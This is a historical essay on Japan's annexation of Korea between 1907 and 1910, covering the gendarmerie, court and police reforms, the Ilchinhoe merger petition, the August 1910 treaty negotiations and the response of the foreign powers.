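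Akashi expected to defeat the insurgents soon, but by now he also wanted gendarmes in every village to help collect taxes, enforce new laws and settle Japanese farmers. Itō had hoped to govern the provinces through Korean offices that Japan controlled from inside, but by agreeing to expand the gendarmerie, he gave Akashi the means to govern them without those offices.

### Judges and magistrates

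Korea had tried to separate its judges from its officials before Japan took up the matter. A law of 1895 created a hierarchy of courts, but only the High Court and the Seoul City Court had their own buildings and professional judges. Elsewhere, governors and magistrates sat as judges, at first as a temporary measure, and they did not want to give up the work. In 1898 the justice minister complained that separate judges had left the governor of Gyeonggi and the mayor of Seoul drawing salaries with little to do, and the government gave them back their courts.

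The reforms of the 1890s separated civil from criminal cases, ended the punishment of traitors' relatives and banned the cruellest methods of execution. Commoners began to bring charges against officials, sometimes successfully, but from about 1902 the justice ministry and higher courts increasingly ignored these charges. Some Korean reformers therefore expected the courts to improve under Japanese influence.

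Article III of the 1907 agreement renewed the attempt to separate the courts from the administration. A cable of 29 July 1907 in the Ashburton Guardian reported that Itō was already "regenerating the tribunals of justice". The unpublished memorandum to the agreement provided for a supreme court, three courts of appeal, eight district courts and 113 local courts. Japanese would head the supreme court and the district courts and hold the chief prosecutors' posts, and every local court would have a Japanese judge. The first of the new courts opened in August 1908.

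A farmer whose magistrate had been taking bribes could now take his case to a trained judge who did not collect his taxes, an improvement that Korean governments had failed to make for more than ten years. But the judge might need an interpreter to understand the farmer. And although the new courts were independent of the Korean government, they were not independent of the Residency-General, because Article IV of the 1907 agreement required Korea to get Itō's consent before appointing or dismissing a senior judge.

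Korean courts also had no power over Japanese settlers. Under the treaty of 1876, Japanese authorities tried Japanese in Korea, and from 1906 the Residency-General ran its own court for them. If a settler took a Korean's land, the owner could not sue him in either the old or the new Korean courts.

The prisons badly needed reform. The changes of the 1890s had replaced banishment with prison labour, but the government could not afford new buildings or enough food for the prisoners. The 1907 memorandum provided for nine prisons with Japanese governors, and a large one opened in Seoul in 1908. Heo Wi, who had led the insurgents' advance party towards the city that January, was among the first men executed there.

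### Ume Kenjirō and the foreigners' courts

Other foreigners had the same privilege as the Japanese. Under treaties Korea had signed since 1882, American, British and other consuls tried their own nationals, an arrangement known as extraterritoriality. This allowed Ernest Bethell, the British editor of the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo*, to attack the protectorate in print while Japan censored Korean editors. Japan could not try him or close his newspaper, so it had to complain to the British authorities. In 1908 a British judge sentenced him to three weeks in prison.

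Japan had also been bound by such treaties, and had ended them partly by writing laws. Van den Berg (2018), in *Politics of codification in Meiji Japan (1868-1912)*, argues that Japan adopted a civil code chiefly to convince the Western powers that its legal system was modern enough to try their citizens. The code came into force in July 1898, and the consular courts in Japan closed the following year.

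Itō wanted to repeat this in Korea. If the country had modern codes, trained judges and decent prisons, the powers would have little excuse for keeping their courts there. Korean reformers had wanted an end to these courts since the 1880s, because it would restore part of their country's sovereignty. For Itō, it would remove a right that other governments still held inside his protectorate.

He brought in Ume Kenjirō, one of the drafters of Japan's civil code, to write the codes. According to Marie Seong-Hak Kim's *Law and Custom in Korea*, Ume was legal adviser to the Korean government from 1906 to 1910. He began with land, and his commission made inquiries before the October 1906 rules on certifying sales. From 1908 a bureau under his guidance sent investigators around the country with 206 questions about marriage, inheritance, tenancy, debt and other matters. Ume meant to base a Korean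 civil code partly on the answers.

Ume also drafted a code of civil procedure in 1908, but Korea never enacted it. The courts instead used procedural rules issued that July, which stayed in use until 1912. Ume's slow progress is not surprising, since Japan had needed about thirty years to produce a civil code it was satisfied with.

Itō planned the legal codes on the assumption that Korea would remain a state with its own laws. By the spring of 1909 he had accepted that Japan would eventually annex the country, and the Japanese cabinet adopted that policy on 6 July. There was then no purpose in a civil code for a separate Korean state.

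Using Japanese judges was also a quicker way to deal with the consular courts. Western governments already trusted these judges to try their citizens in Japan, and might accept them in Korea long before they trusted a new Korean code. Japan therefore stopped trying to improve Korea's courts on Korea's behalf and prepared to take them over.

### The memorandum of July 1909

Itō had resigned in June, and in July he went to Seoul, officially to say goodbye to the emperor. After a garden party at the Residency-General on Saturday 10 July, he and his successor, Sone Arasuke, met the prime minister, Yi Wan-yong, and the interior minister, Pak Je-sun. Itō and Sone asked them to agree to hand over the courts and abolish the army ministry. This surprised almost everyone in Seoul, according to *Notes from Japan* (1909), a report by the Tokyo correspondent of the *Hongkong Weekly Press*.

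Yi and Pak said they had to consult their colleagues. The ministers of war, justice and education strongly opposed the proposals, and the cabinet could not agree and decided to resign. On Sunday Yi and Pak reported this to Sone, who asked them to think again, and the ministers gave way. Yi and Sone signed the memorandum on Monday evening, 12 July. The correspondent thought the changes were probably good for Korea but that the way Japan had obtained them would deeply offend Koreans.

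His account is second-hand, since he was writing from Tokyo, and he does not explain why the ministers changed their minds. But he was generally sympathetic to the reforms, which makes his criticism of Itō's methods more credible. A telegram of 14 July in the China Overland Trade Report's *Far Eastern Telegrams* (1909) also called the move unexpected, and reported that police were guarding the houses of prominent officials. It wrongly stated that the memorandum covered the army; the Korean government abolished the army ministry separately at the end of the month.

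The memorandum had five articles. Korea entrusted its courts and prisons to Japan until both were recognised as complete, with no indication of who would decide this. Japan would appoint qualified Japanese and Koreans as officials of the courts, which were now Japanese but would generally apply Korean law to Koreans. Korean local officials had to take directions from the Japanese authorities on judicial matters. Japan would also pay for the courts and prisons, which relieved the Korean budget but removed the last practical reason for keeping the justice ministry, which closed at the end of October.

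Newspapers in Tokyo welcomed the agreement as a step towards abolishing extraterritoriality, according to the China Overland Trade Report's telegram of 16 July. The Japanese ambassador in Washington left a copy of the agreement with the American government the next day, as the list of correspondence in the State Department's *Administration of affairs in Korea* (1909) records. Japan's note of 18 October, printed in the State Department's *The Japanese Chargé to the Secretary of State* (1909), announced that Japan would run Korea's courts and prisons from 1 November. The change would not affect the jurisdiction of the treaty powers, but Japan hoped that they would find in the reforms "all the essential guaranties of good judicial administration".

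The consuls kept their courts until annexation. According to an official Japanese report reproduced by Wetherall, Korea's treaties then lapsed and consular jurisdiction "naturally became extinct". Itō had hoped that legal reform would end the privilege by itself. It did not, though it may have made Western governments more willing to accept the change.

Ume died in Seoul in August 1910, a few days after Japan and Korea signed the annexation treaty. His survey outlasted the plan for Korean codes. Van den Berg notes that when Japan brought its own civil code into force in Korea, it left an important place for Korean custom. The survey's findings helped Japanese judges decide what that custom was. The judges could also change it through their rulings, which they used to bring Korean law closer to Japan's.

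### The police memorandum of June 1910

After July 1909 the police were the last large part of the justice system that was still legally Korean. Sone accepted that the insurgency required more gendarmes, but he regarded them as a temporary measure. Akashi gave up command of the gendarmerie in July 1909 but remained the garrison's chief of staff. Early in 1910, after Sone returned to Japan, Akashi complained to Terauchi Masatake, the army minister, that two forces were doing the same work in the same places. He thought this was wasteful and caused quarrels among junior officers.

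He had a point about the duplication, but merging the forces did not require putting soldiers in charge. Matsui's bureau had been studying the police in Egypt, which Itō had taken as a model for the protectorate. In February 1910 the bureau submitted a paper that drew on the Egyptian experience to argue against military command and for keeping the police within the provincial administration. Sone, who received it first, had little influence left by then, and Terauchi, who received it later, ignored it.

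Terauchi preferred a proposal by his legal aide, Akiyama Masanosuke, that the head of the gendarmerie should also head the civil police, at least until order returned. Terauchi became Resident-General on 30 May, and Akashi returned to the gendarmerie on 15 June. Akashi reached Seoul five days later with the papers for the Korean government and gave them to Ishizuka Eizō, a senior official of the Residency-General, to negotiate.

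The Korean cabinet agreed unanimously, and on 24 June Pak Je-sun, as acting prime minister, exchanged the memorandum with Terauchi. Korea entrusted its police to Japan until its police system was complete, a condition much like the one in the memorandum on the courts. This time Japan asked Korea to keep paying for the service it was giving up. There is no sign that the ministers resisted as they had a year earlier. They had less to defend, since Japanese officials already commanded the force.

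*Japan's Next Coup* (1910), in the Dominion, carried a cable from Seoul dated 29 June reporting that the Korean police were under Japanese control until their reorganisation. A Japanese ordinance of the same day set out the reorganisation, under which Akashi became head of all the police in Korea and the gendarmerie commander in each province became the provincial police chief. None of the thirteen civilian police chiefs kept his post. Of their successors, six came from other branches of the army, four from gendarmerie units in Japan and only three from the gendarmerie in Korea. Matsui went back to Japan, as did about half of the senior Japanese civil police officers.

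This change was much sharper than those annexation brought to the rest of the government, where most senior Japanese officials kept their posts. The civil police remained, with about 6,000 men in 1911 alongside some 7,700 gendarmes and auxiliaries, but they now took orders from soldiers. The gendarmerie's own records describe the handover and the merger as prerequisites for annexation. Between June and August, Japan sent another 1,000 gendarmes to Korea and stationed 300 of them in Seoul to prepare for the change of government.

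## Sovereignty: the merger petition, the decision in Tokyo and the treaty of August 1910

Annexation had been Japan's policy for almost a year when the gendarmerie took over the Korean police in June 1910. Itō had spent three years governing through a separate Korean state. He accepted annexation in April 1909, soon after his last attempt to win Koreans over failed.

### The decision of 1909

In November 1908 Itō proposed that Emperor Sunjong tour the country. Tours by the Meiji emperor had helped the Japanese get used to a new government, and Itō hoped that Sunjong could persuade Koreans to rely on Japan. Lone describes the journeys in a study of the Japanese prime minister, *General Katsura Tarō and the Japanese Empire in East Asia, 1874–1913* (1989). In January 1909 Sunjong visited the south, where a Japanese fleet of ten ships was waiting for him at Busan. At Daegu, Itō told four hundred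 local notables that the two countries should join their strength, and that anyone who wanted to fight Japan alone could go ahead and try.

The second journey, to the north, went badly. Few Japanese lived there, and the *Keijō Shimpō*, a Japanese newspaper in Seoul hostile to Itō, reported that Koreans had given him "a very chilling reception". The tours may have worked against him. In *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe 一進会 Studies*, the historian Suh Young-hee (2016) argues that they encouraged ordinary Koreans to see loyalty to the emperor as a form of patriotism.

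Komura, the foreign minister, drafted a memorandum on annexation in March. On 10 April he and Katsura went to discuss it with Itō at his house in Ōiso, on the coast near Tokyo, expecting an argument. Itō agreed at once. His only concern was timing, which worried them too. Lone thinks Itō had concluded that the two peoples could not be reconciled soon, while the guerrilla war was expensive, damaged Japan's prestige and killed many Koreans.

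The cabinet adopted the policy on 6 July, and the Meiji emperor approved it the same day. *日韓合邦運動と杉山茂丸* (Nishio Yōtarō, 1973), a study of the Japanese campaign for a merger, quotes the policy's two main points. Japan would annex Korea at a suitable time. Until then, it would use its powers as protector with annexation in mind and build up its real strength in the country. The policy set no date for annexation and did not specify how Japan would carry it out.

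The ministers settled what "annexation" meant. Kurachi Tetsukichi, the Foreign Ministry official who worked on the text, later recalled that many Japanese were talking loosely about a union with Korea. Some imagined two equal countries joining, and others a dual state like Austria-Hungary. Kurachi wanted a term that made clear Korea would cease to exist and become Japanese territory, but that did not sound too violent. He chose *heigō*, then an uncommon word, and the government used it in official documents from then on. The usual word in public debate was *gappō*, a merger of countries, and the difference mattered a great deal to the Koreans who asked for a merger that December.

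Katsura wanted a pliable successor to Itō. "A strong man isn't needed to hasten matters," he wrote to Yamagata on 17 April, recommending Sone Arasuke as someone they could direct on any matter. In the same letter he suggested it would be best to have the Korean emperor or government "commit some indiscretion". Katsura's biographer left this phrase out when he printed the letter, and a later historian restored it. Gojong had lost his throne over just such an indiscretion, the Hague mission of 1907.

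Itō resigned in June. Yi Wan-yong had once told him that he would leave the cabinet when Itō gave up his post, but Yi remained prime minister.

### Harbin

In the autumn Katsura and Gotō Shimpei, the communications minister, arranged for Itō to meet the Russian finance minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, at Harbin in Manchuria to find out how Russia would react to an annexation. On 26 October 1909 An Jung-geun, the guerrilla who had led men into Korea from Russian territory the year before, shot Itō dead at the railway station. The talks never took place, and Japan did not raise annexation with Russia again until the following spring.

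When a Japanese prosecutor questioned him, An listed fifteen reasons for the killing. He blamed Itō for the murder of Queen Min, the treaties of 1905 and 1907, Gojong's removal, the disbandment of the army and the killing of innocent Koreans. He also accused Itō of seizing Korea's railways, mines and forests, and of deceiving the Japanese emperor by telling him that Korea was at peace. An said that Japan had gone to war with Russia promising to protect the peace of East Asia, and that Itō had broken that promise. At his trial in Port Arthur, An argued that he had acted as an officer of the Righteous Armies and that the court should treat him as a prisoner of war. The court sentenced him to death, and the Japanese hanged him on 26 March 1910.

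Some of these charges were much better founded than others. Itō had negotiated both treaties himself, and his threat of war had helped bring down Gojong. He was prime minister when the queen was murdered, but no good evidence connects him with the crime. An was also wrong to think that Itō had misled an otherwise well-meaning government. The cabinet had already decided on annexation, and Itō had agreed to it, though An had no way of knowing this.

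Katsura was with the British ambassador, Claude MacDonald, when the first report of the killing reached Tokyo. He assured MacDonald that Japan would not take revenge for the act of one madman and that its policy towards Korea would "remain unchanged". This was true but misleading, because the British government took the unchanged policy to be Itō's gradual reform of a protectorate, when it had been annexation since July. According to Katsura, the Japanese had long been watching Koreans in China, and Lone notes that nobody has explained how An evaded this surveillance.

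### The Ilchinhoe

The Ilchinhoe, or Advancement Society, was the largest political organisation in Korea. Song Byeong-jun, who had spent years in Japan, founded its forerunner in August 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War. According to Peter Duus, quoted by Frog in a Well, he probably wanted to recruit labourers for the Japanese army's railway to the Chinese border. His group soon merged with a much larger one led by Yi Yong-gu, a former leader of the Tonghak, the religious movement behind the peasant rising of 1894. Song brought connections with the Japanese army, which funded the society, and Yi brought followers in the countryside.

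The society claimed a million members, and Yi Yong-gu petitioned in the name of a million Koreans, but the actual membership was perhaps a tenth of that. A Wikipedia article copied by Wikiwand cites a Japanese record that gives about 800,000 members and a 1910 survey by the Resident-General that gives about 90,000. The lower figure is more believable because the Resident-General's office had to police the society and had no reason to exaggerate its size. Even 90,000 members would have been exceptional for a Korean political group.

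Historians disagree about whose organisation it was. Young Ick Lew calls it a front that Japan created and financed to make it look as if the Korean people wanted a protectorate. Duus finds that Japanese officials were ambivalent about it from the start, and that its most enthusiastic Japanese supporters were patriotic societies. Bruce Cumings thinks nationalist historians have gone too far in claiming that it had few members and that all of them wanted to betray the country.

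Lone argues that the Ilchinhoe had aims of its own. Its best-known Japanese patron, Uchida Ryōhei, founded the Kokuryūkai, a nationalist society that wanted Japan to expand on the continent. Lone points out that the Ilchinhoe had fixed its programme long before Uchida met Song in October 1906, although Uchida is often said to have controlled it. Itō told the British consul-general in 1908 that the Ilchinhoe's members were patriots with rather primitive ideas about progress. He had warned Tokyo that they would join other Koreans in "determined resistance" if Japan proposed annexation.

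Yumi Moon's *Populist Collaborators* (2013), the fullest English-language study of the society, describes its members as reformers who fought officials over local taxes and wanted to change the relationship between the people and the government. According to the summary published by Stanford University, they were willing to give up the monarchy's sovereignty if this would secure the people's rights and equality. Japanese officials and the Korean elite both disliked them for it.

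Suh accepts that Moon has shown a real popular movement but doubts that its leaders represented the public. The society withheld certain taxes from the imperial household and used the money to found a school. But some members took up tenants' complaints and then took the supervisors' jobs. The campaign against the palace's income also suited the Residency-General, which wanted to weaken Gojong. Most members came from outside the aristocracy, and educated reformers looked down on them. Suh thinks the leaders turned to Japan because aristocrats like Yi Wan-yong stood between them and high office.

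Lew's description fits the society's money and its usefulness to Japan, but it cannot explain the tax protests, which began before Japan had a policy on such matters. Moon's explains why tens of thousands of people joined. Neither description implies that the members wanted their country to disappear. Many were already leaving in 1907 because of the society's part in removing Gojong, and the Righteous Armies hunted those who stayed. During its sweep through Jeolla in the autumn of 1909, the Japanese army also wiped out a group of Ilchinhoe members it had mistaken for guerrillas. It paid their families and kept the killings quiet.

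Song was never an easy ally. He joined Yi Wan-yong's cabinet in 1907 and pressed for Gojong's removal. When Itō asked him why Korea had no beautiful women, Song replied that Hideyoshi, the Japanese ruler who invaded Korea in the 1590s, had taken them all. In early 1909 he nearly came to blows with a chamberlain on the imperial train, and that February he lost his post as interior minister.

### Sugiyama and the petition

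Sugiyama Shigemaru held no office, but he knew Katsura, Yamagata and most of the other men who ran Japan. He carried messages between them and the leaders of the Ilchinhoe. Nishio reconstructs the campaign using a 1923 pamphlet in which Sugiyama confessed to much of what he had done. Sugiyama was a boastful witness, and in a later book he advised readers to discount his memory by 20 or 30 per cent.

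The society's leaders asked Sugiyama to become their adviser in the summer of 1909. He says he refused at first because a loyal Japanese subject should not advise a foreign political body. Katsura and Komura told him that he was right to refuse, but that on certain conditions the position might be very useful. He accepted in August, under a contract that obliged Song and Yi Yong-gu to agree with any opinion he put forward. The cabinet had adopted annexation six weeks earlier. Nishio thinks nobody told Sugiyama this, and that the two ministers encouraged him to think the whole plan was his own.

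Komura compared the government's difficulty to a courtship. Japan had promised to protect Korea, he said, and could not decently propose marriage, but it would not have to refuse if Korea proposed. Katsura was more careful. He thought it impossible that Koreans would ask anyone to take their country when even the tribes of Taiwan fought to keep their villages. According to another account that Lone cites, Katsura said he would not hinder such a request and would allow it if it came, but that the timing had to be right.

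Sugiyama says he then gave Song and Yi a choice. He told them that Koreans would become like animals on a farm if Japan acted first, but that if Korea asked for a merger, the two countries would be like partners in a company and Koreans would have the same standing as Japanese. The two men answered that their countrymen would call them traitors either way. Nishio doubts that the conversation took place as Sugiyama tells it, and points out that Yi had held these ideas for some time. Yi had taken them partly from Tarui Tōkichi, a Japanese writer who wanted the countries of East Asia to unite.

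In September the Ilchinhoe allied with two other political groups, one of them the Daehan Hyeophoe, or Korea Association. Sugiyama told Katsura that a joint appeal for union would soon follow. When Katsura asked Sone for his opinion, Sone correctly replied that the other two groups only wanted to bring down Yi Wan-yong's cabinet and that the alliance would not last.

Uchida and his Japanese colleagues drafted the petition in Tokyo and showed it to Katsura, Yamagata and Terauchi. On 4 December 1909 the Ilchinhoe presented it in Seoul, over Yi Yong-gu's name, to Emperor Sunjong, Sone and Yi Wan-yong. It asked for a *gappō*. Former members wrote in 1920 that Sugiyama's deputy had told a general meeting what Katsura and Komura intended by this: the two sovereigns would agree as equals to form one country, and the two peoples would have equal political and social rights. The members gave their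 support on that understanding.

The deputy may have exaggerated what the ministers had promised, or the members may have remembered the terms as better than they were. But Yi had been talking with Uchida about a federation since 1906, and a federation was plainly different from the *heigō* that the cabinet had approved in July. The petitioners were offering to give up Korea's separate existence in exchange for equality, but Japan had already decided to end that separate existence without granting equality.

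### How Koreans, Sone and Tokyo received it

The petition split the Ilchinhoe's allies and then the society itself. The Daehan Hyeophoe refused to support it, apparently after taking a bribe from Yi Wan-yong. Its public explanation was surprisingly mild. It argued that Korea could still manage without a merger, and that all Koreans might naturally want one once the country was strong and enlightened. Lone reads this as a sign that Korean attitudes to Japan were more complicated than historians usually suppose. They probably were, but a group that had apparently taken a bribe and was publishing under Japanese censorship is poor evidence for it. The Ilchinhoe's ordinary members are better evidence, because large numbers of them left the society in the provinces, and its leaders had to start professing support for the Korean court.

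Sone rejected the petition and banned the Ilchinhoe's meetings, but he refused when Korean ministers asked him to dissolve the society. This was too neutral for Terauchi, the army minister, who was hearing Sugiyama's complaints about Sone. By mid-December General Ōkubo Haruno, the new garrison commander, reported that he had persuaded Sone to be more lenient with the society.

According to the Kokuryūkai's history of the affair, Sone turned the petition down three times and Katsura then ordered him, in vain, to accept it. Lone doubts this. On 17 December, a day after the supposed third refusal, Komura told MacDonald that Japan's policy would not change for some time. The cabinet had not yet discussed who would govern an annexed Korea, and Katsura was not a man to act without preparation. Lone suggests that Katsura supported the Ilchinhoe just enough to stop it from collapsing or escaping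 Japanese control. On 2 February 1910 Katsura let the Ilchinhoe know that the government had received its petition and that the society could leave the matter to him.

Nishio gives the petition much more importance, arguing that Japan could not easily turn a treaty of protection into an annexation and could not have moved so fast without stealing the results of the merger movement. The events of 1910 do not support this very well. Terauchi negotiated with the cabinet that the Ilchinhoe had tried to overthrow, and the treaty does not mention a petition. The society did help Japan by frightening Yi Wan-yong.

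Yi had good personal reasons to oppose the petition. He had worked with Japan to preserve a Korean government, which he headed, and a merger on the Ilchinhoe's terms would have given the credit, and probably his office, to Song. In December 1909 he was spending money to defeat the petition, although it asked for something milder than the treaty he later signed, which gave up Korea's sovereignty. That month a young Korean stabbed him, and he was still recovering the following summer.

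### Terauchi's preparations

Sone did not oppose annexation. He wrote to Katsura in January 1910 that it would be best if the Korean emperor asked for it, and that he would follow Katsura's direction. But Sone was dying, and Katsura briefly considered going to Seoul himself before choosing Terauchi to replace him. Terauchi kept his post as army minister. In early May Katsura told the politician Hara Kei that Japan would annex Korea that autumn. Hara preferred a gradual policy and wrote in his diary that Katsura was hurrying because he wanted the glory.

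Terauchi's advisers also disagreed about the timing. Akiyama Masanosuke, his legal aide, wanted to go slowly to calm Korean and Western opinion. Komatsu Midori, head of foreign affairs at the Residency-General, replied that four years of going slowly had not made Koreans less hostile. He said that Britain and the United States would probably not object seriously, and that delay would only prolong the uncertainty. Terauchi sided with Komatsu.

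A committee met at the prime minister's residence to work out the details. It suggested renaming Korea Nankaidō, roughly "southern sea circuit", to match Hokkaidō in the north, but the government turned this down. The committee also decided that Sunjong should join Japan's imperial family as a grand duke.

Terauchi reached Seoul on 23 July, and Yi Wan-yong returned six days later. Yi's wounds gave him an honourable excuse to resign, and he considered fleeing. But Song had repeatedly offered to form a cabinet for Terauchi if Yi made trouble, and was now waiting at Shimonoseki, the Japanese port for the ferry to Busan. Yi feared what Song would concede. According to Sugiyama, the Ilchinhoe was also ready to seize the government on a signal from him if Yi refused to sign.

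### The talks of August 1910

Terauchi proposed annexation to Yi on 16 August. The fullest account of the following days comes from Komatsu, who published his recollections as *韓国併合事情* ("The Circumstances of the Annexation of Korea"). He had argued for immediate annexation and was proud of how smoothly it went, so he had a strong motive to describe the agreement as friendly. He is also sometimes careless, as when he writes that Korea had almost no debts for Japan to take over, although it had borrowed millions of yen from Japanese banks.

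On 18 August Yi read the draft treaty, told Terauchi that he had no general objection, and took it to his cabinet that afternoon. Pak Je-sun, the interior minister, and Go Yeong-hui, the finance minister, agreed readily. The education minister, Yi Yong-jik (some sources call him Yi Yong-sik), did not agree. He said that a subject should die when his sovereign is humiliated, and he would hardly listen to the explanation.

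Yi Yong-jik's vote alone could not stop the treaty, but a protest in front of the emperor would have been awkward. Komatsu says everyone remembered Han Gyu-seol in 1905 and the suicides that followed. The prime minister therefore ordered Yi Yong-jik to inspect flood damage in the provinces, but he pleaded illness and stayed in Seoul. On the day of the imperial conference, the Residency-General sent an interpreter named Kawakami, who was more than six feet tall, to pay him a sick call. Kawakami made small talk until noon. The court did not summon Yi Yong-jik, on the grounds that he was ill, and he had no idea that it was about to meet.

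Komatsu adds that when Yi Yong-jik learned how generous the terms were, he declared that he had no objection after all. Japan gave him the second post at the old Confucian academy in Seoul. Komatsu admits that it put Pak Je-sun above him in case he spread dangerous ideas there. In 1919 Yi Yong-jik petitioned Japan for Korean independence and lost the title it had given him. His petition shows that the caution was justified and makes Komatsu's story that he changed his mind hard to believe.

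The prime minister also needed a document from Sunjong giving him full powers to sign, and he suspected that courtiers would make trouble if they heard the details too early. On 19 August he gave the minister of the household and the grand chamberlain only an outline. If the court withheld the document, he planned to show the emperor the treaty itself, get his approval on the spot and sign. He thought that Korean custom might allow this. At the prime minister's request, Terauchi spoke to the two courtiers on 21 August and told them that the conference must be more than a formality and that representatives of every group at court should attend.

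The prime minister also sent an outline to the former emperor, Gojong, through an attendant. Gojong replied that he took no part in politics, left everything to his son and had no opinion. He had said much the same when Terauchi first called on him, and after The Hague he had little to gain by saying anything else.

On the morning of 22 August the two courtiers spent about half an hour with Sunjong. According to Komatsu, the emperor said that since the outcome was already settled, it was better to finish quickly. The conference was due to begin at one o'clock but started an hour late because the prince representing the imperial family was holding his birthday party. Four ministers attended, along with the prince, the emperor's chief aide-de-camp and Kim Yun-sik, who represented the elder statesmen. Sunjong announced that he was ceding the government of Korea, signed the full powers and had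 the state seal put on them. The prime minister then went through the treaty article by article, and nobody objected.

At four o'clock he was at Terauchi's residence with the agriculture minister. He said the draft was perfectly clear and needed no discussion, and he wanted no side agreements because he trusted the Japanese government's good faith. They finished signing by five.

Yi made three requests only after he had signed. He asked Japan to find livelihoods for the Korean people, to treat the imperial house well, and to give education its own government office so that Koreans would not feel inferior. Terauchi said that he would do his best, but that schools could spread only gradually. A politician who wanted these things badly would have asked for them before signing, though Yi may have known that he could not get them in writing.

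Sunjong's message arrived soon afterwards. He said he no longer had anything to do with affairs of state and wished only to manage his household and keep up the rites for his ancestors. He worried that Japan might dismiss too many of his staff. He had heard that his allowance would stay the same and was grateful.

In Komatsu's own account, a large interpreter kept one minister at home, courtiers did not see the terms until the day before, and there was a plan for doing without the emperor's written authority, yet he presents all of this as harmonious. *Treaties Leading to Japan's Annexation of Korea* (2016) lists the agreement as one of five that Japan forced on Korea, and historians still dispute whether it was valid.

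### The treaty

The treaty of annexation has a preamble and eight short articles. In the first article, according to the English text in the Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty of Annexation to Japan* (1913), the emperor of Korea makes a "complete and permanent cession" of all his rights of sovereignty, and in the second the emperor of Japan accepts it. These two articles were enough to end the Korean state. Nearly all the earlier agreements had left room for Korea to recover something, at least on paper, but this treaty left none.

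Three of the other six articles deal with rank and money. Article III promised titles, honours and "sufficient annual grants" to Sunjong, Gojong, the crown prince and their families. Article IV promised suitable treatment and funds to the rest of the imperial house. Article V promised peerages and money to Koreans for "meritorious services", a group that included the men who were arranging the treaty.

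Articles VI and VII dealt with ordinary Koreans. Japan took over the whole government and undertook to protect the persons and property of Koreans who obeyed the law. It would also employ Koreans who accepted the new regime loyally and were qualified, but only "so far as circumstances permit". Neither article mentioned equal rights, a vote or an assembly. Article VIII brought the treaty into force on the day of its publication.

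The treaty specifies no sums, but the household continued to receive 1.5 million yen a year. Japan had considered making Sunjong a grand duke, but Yi Wan-yong asked during the talks that he be called king, and Japan gave him the title "King Yi". It also created peerages for 76 Koreans, a few of whom refused them. Yi Wan-yong became a count and Song a viscount. Japan replaced the country's name, Korean Empire (*Daehan Jeguk*), with *Chōsen*, the Japanese reading of Joseon.

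### The week before publication

Japan kept the treaty secret for a week. Kim Ji-hyung (2011), in *The Japanese Annexation of Korea as Viewed from the British and American Press*, attributes the delay to fear of a furious reaction. The authorities banned public speeches and meetings, silenced the press and questioned people who stood in small groups. Since May, Korean newspapers had been able to print only occasional hints about a "Korean question", quoted from the Japanese press. The *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* finally reported the treaty on 28 August, the day before it took effect, according to *조작된 「조선총독보고 한국병합시말」* (2010), which argues that Terauchi's official report on the negotiations was fabricated.

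Komatsu remembered the week as quiet. He told a Korean servant that the man would soon become a Japanese subject and should leave the house now if he disliked the idea. The servant said he was grateful and asked whether Korea did not already belong to Japan. He was talking to his employer, so his gratitude may not have been sincere, but his question was reasonable after five years of the protectorate. Some Japanese were more nervous. Two who lodged with Kim Yun-sik slipped away from his house at night because they expected Koreans to attack them.

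An editor from *The Times* of London came to Seoul about a week after the annexation, expecting to hear gunfire. He saw no soldiers and asked Terauchi whether he had any troops in the city. Terauchi replied that soldiers were like swords, not to be drawn without need, and that he had even put fewer uniformed policemen on the streets than usual. Komatsu adds that the authorities had posted policemen in plain clothes. The calm showed how well the police had prepared and how few insurgents were left. It is weak evidence of what people in Seoul thought, because they had no lawful way to express it.

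The treaty came into force on 29 August. Korean law would have lapsed with the Korean state, so an emergency ordinance kept the existing laws in effect, and most government offices kept working as before.

### The end of the Ilchinhoe

When rumours of the signing reached Sugiyama, he telegraphed Terauchi to say that his friends in Seoul and Shimonoseki were waiting for his instructions. Terauchi answered that the movements of Sugiyama's friends did not concern him, and that he was in good health. Sugiyama wrote to him three more times. In one letter he asked for the imperial edict on annexation to promise equal treatment, because the Ilchinhoe had petitioned on that condition. He says he never received a reply.

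The new government did not want a mass party, even a friendly one, and the Ilchinhoe disbanded on 26 September 1910. Yi Yong-gu went to Japan for his health. In March 1911 he wrote to a Japanese friend from the merger campaign, asking whether Sugiyama and Uchida had been deceived, or whether he and Song had. When Sugiyama visited his sickbed, Yi took his hand and said he had been cheated. Yi died in 1912.

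Nine years after the petition, huge crowds of Koreans demonstrated for independence. In May 1920 former Ilchinhoe members from all thirteen provinces sent Sugiyama a letter, which Nishio prints in full. They wrote that they had believed his promises and that other Koreans now regarded them as traitors with human faces and the hearts of beasts. They said they had resolved to die in apology to their countrymen, and they invited him to do the same. Sugiyama replied that their complaint was entirely justified and sent Uchida to Korea to calm them.

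## Why no other power intervened

None of the governments that had treaties with Korea opposed the annexation of August 1910. Britain had accepted Japanese control of Korea five years earlier, and the United States and Russia had done so in stages between 1905 and 1907.

The United States, Britain and Russia had all once promised Korea some help. The American treaty of 1882 promised "good offices", which meant trying to bring the two sides of a dispute together, not fighting for either. Britain's treaty of 1883 and Russia's of 1884 had similar clauses, but Gojong relied mainly on the American one. Johnson notes in *Early American Perceptions of Korea and Washington's Korea Policy, 1882-1905* (2011) that Gojong also gave American companies some of his most valuable concessions, in gold mining, railways and electricity, to give their country a reason to defend his. Kim, who strongly defends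 Gojong, concedes that scholars disagree on whether the good offices clause created any obligation.

### The understandings of 1905

Before the war with Russia, Britain often tried to restrain Japan in Korea. During the talks that led to the alliance of 1902, Japan asked for freedom of action there and Britain refused, partly because it feared being drawn into a war. Katayama shows from British records that Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, hoped the alliance would help Korea resist further encroachment. In February 1903 John Jordan, the British minister in Seoul, discussed Korean neutrality with his Japanese counterpart, Hayashi Gonsuke, who rejected the idea. The British expected Japan to lose a war with Russia, which would then dominate East Asia.

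Japan's victories changed British policy. When the two governments began to renegotiate their alliance in March 1905, Britain wanted it to cover India, Japan wanted a protectorate over Korea, and each eventually agreed to the other's demand. In the new alliance, signed on 12 August, Britain recognised Japan's right to take "measures of guidance, control and protection" in Korea, provided that all nations could still trade there on equal terms. The two governments had recognised Korea's independence in the 1902 alliance, but they did not mention it in the new one. When Jordan complained in September that the Japanese army was still intimidating Koreans although the war was over, his government had already consented to Japanese control of Korea in the treaty.

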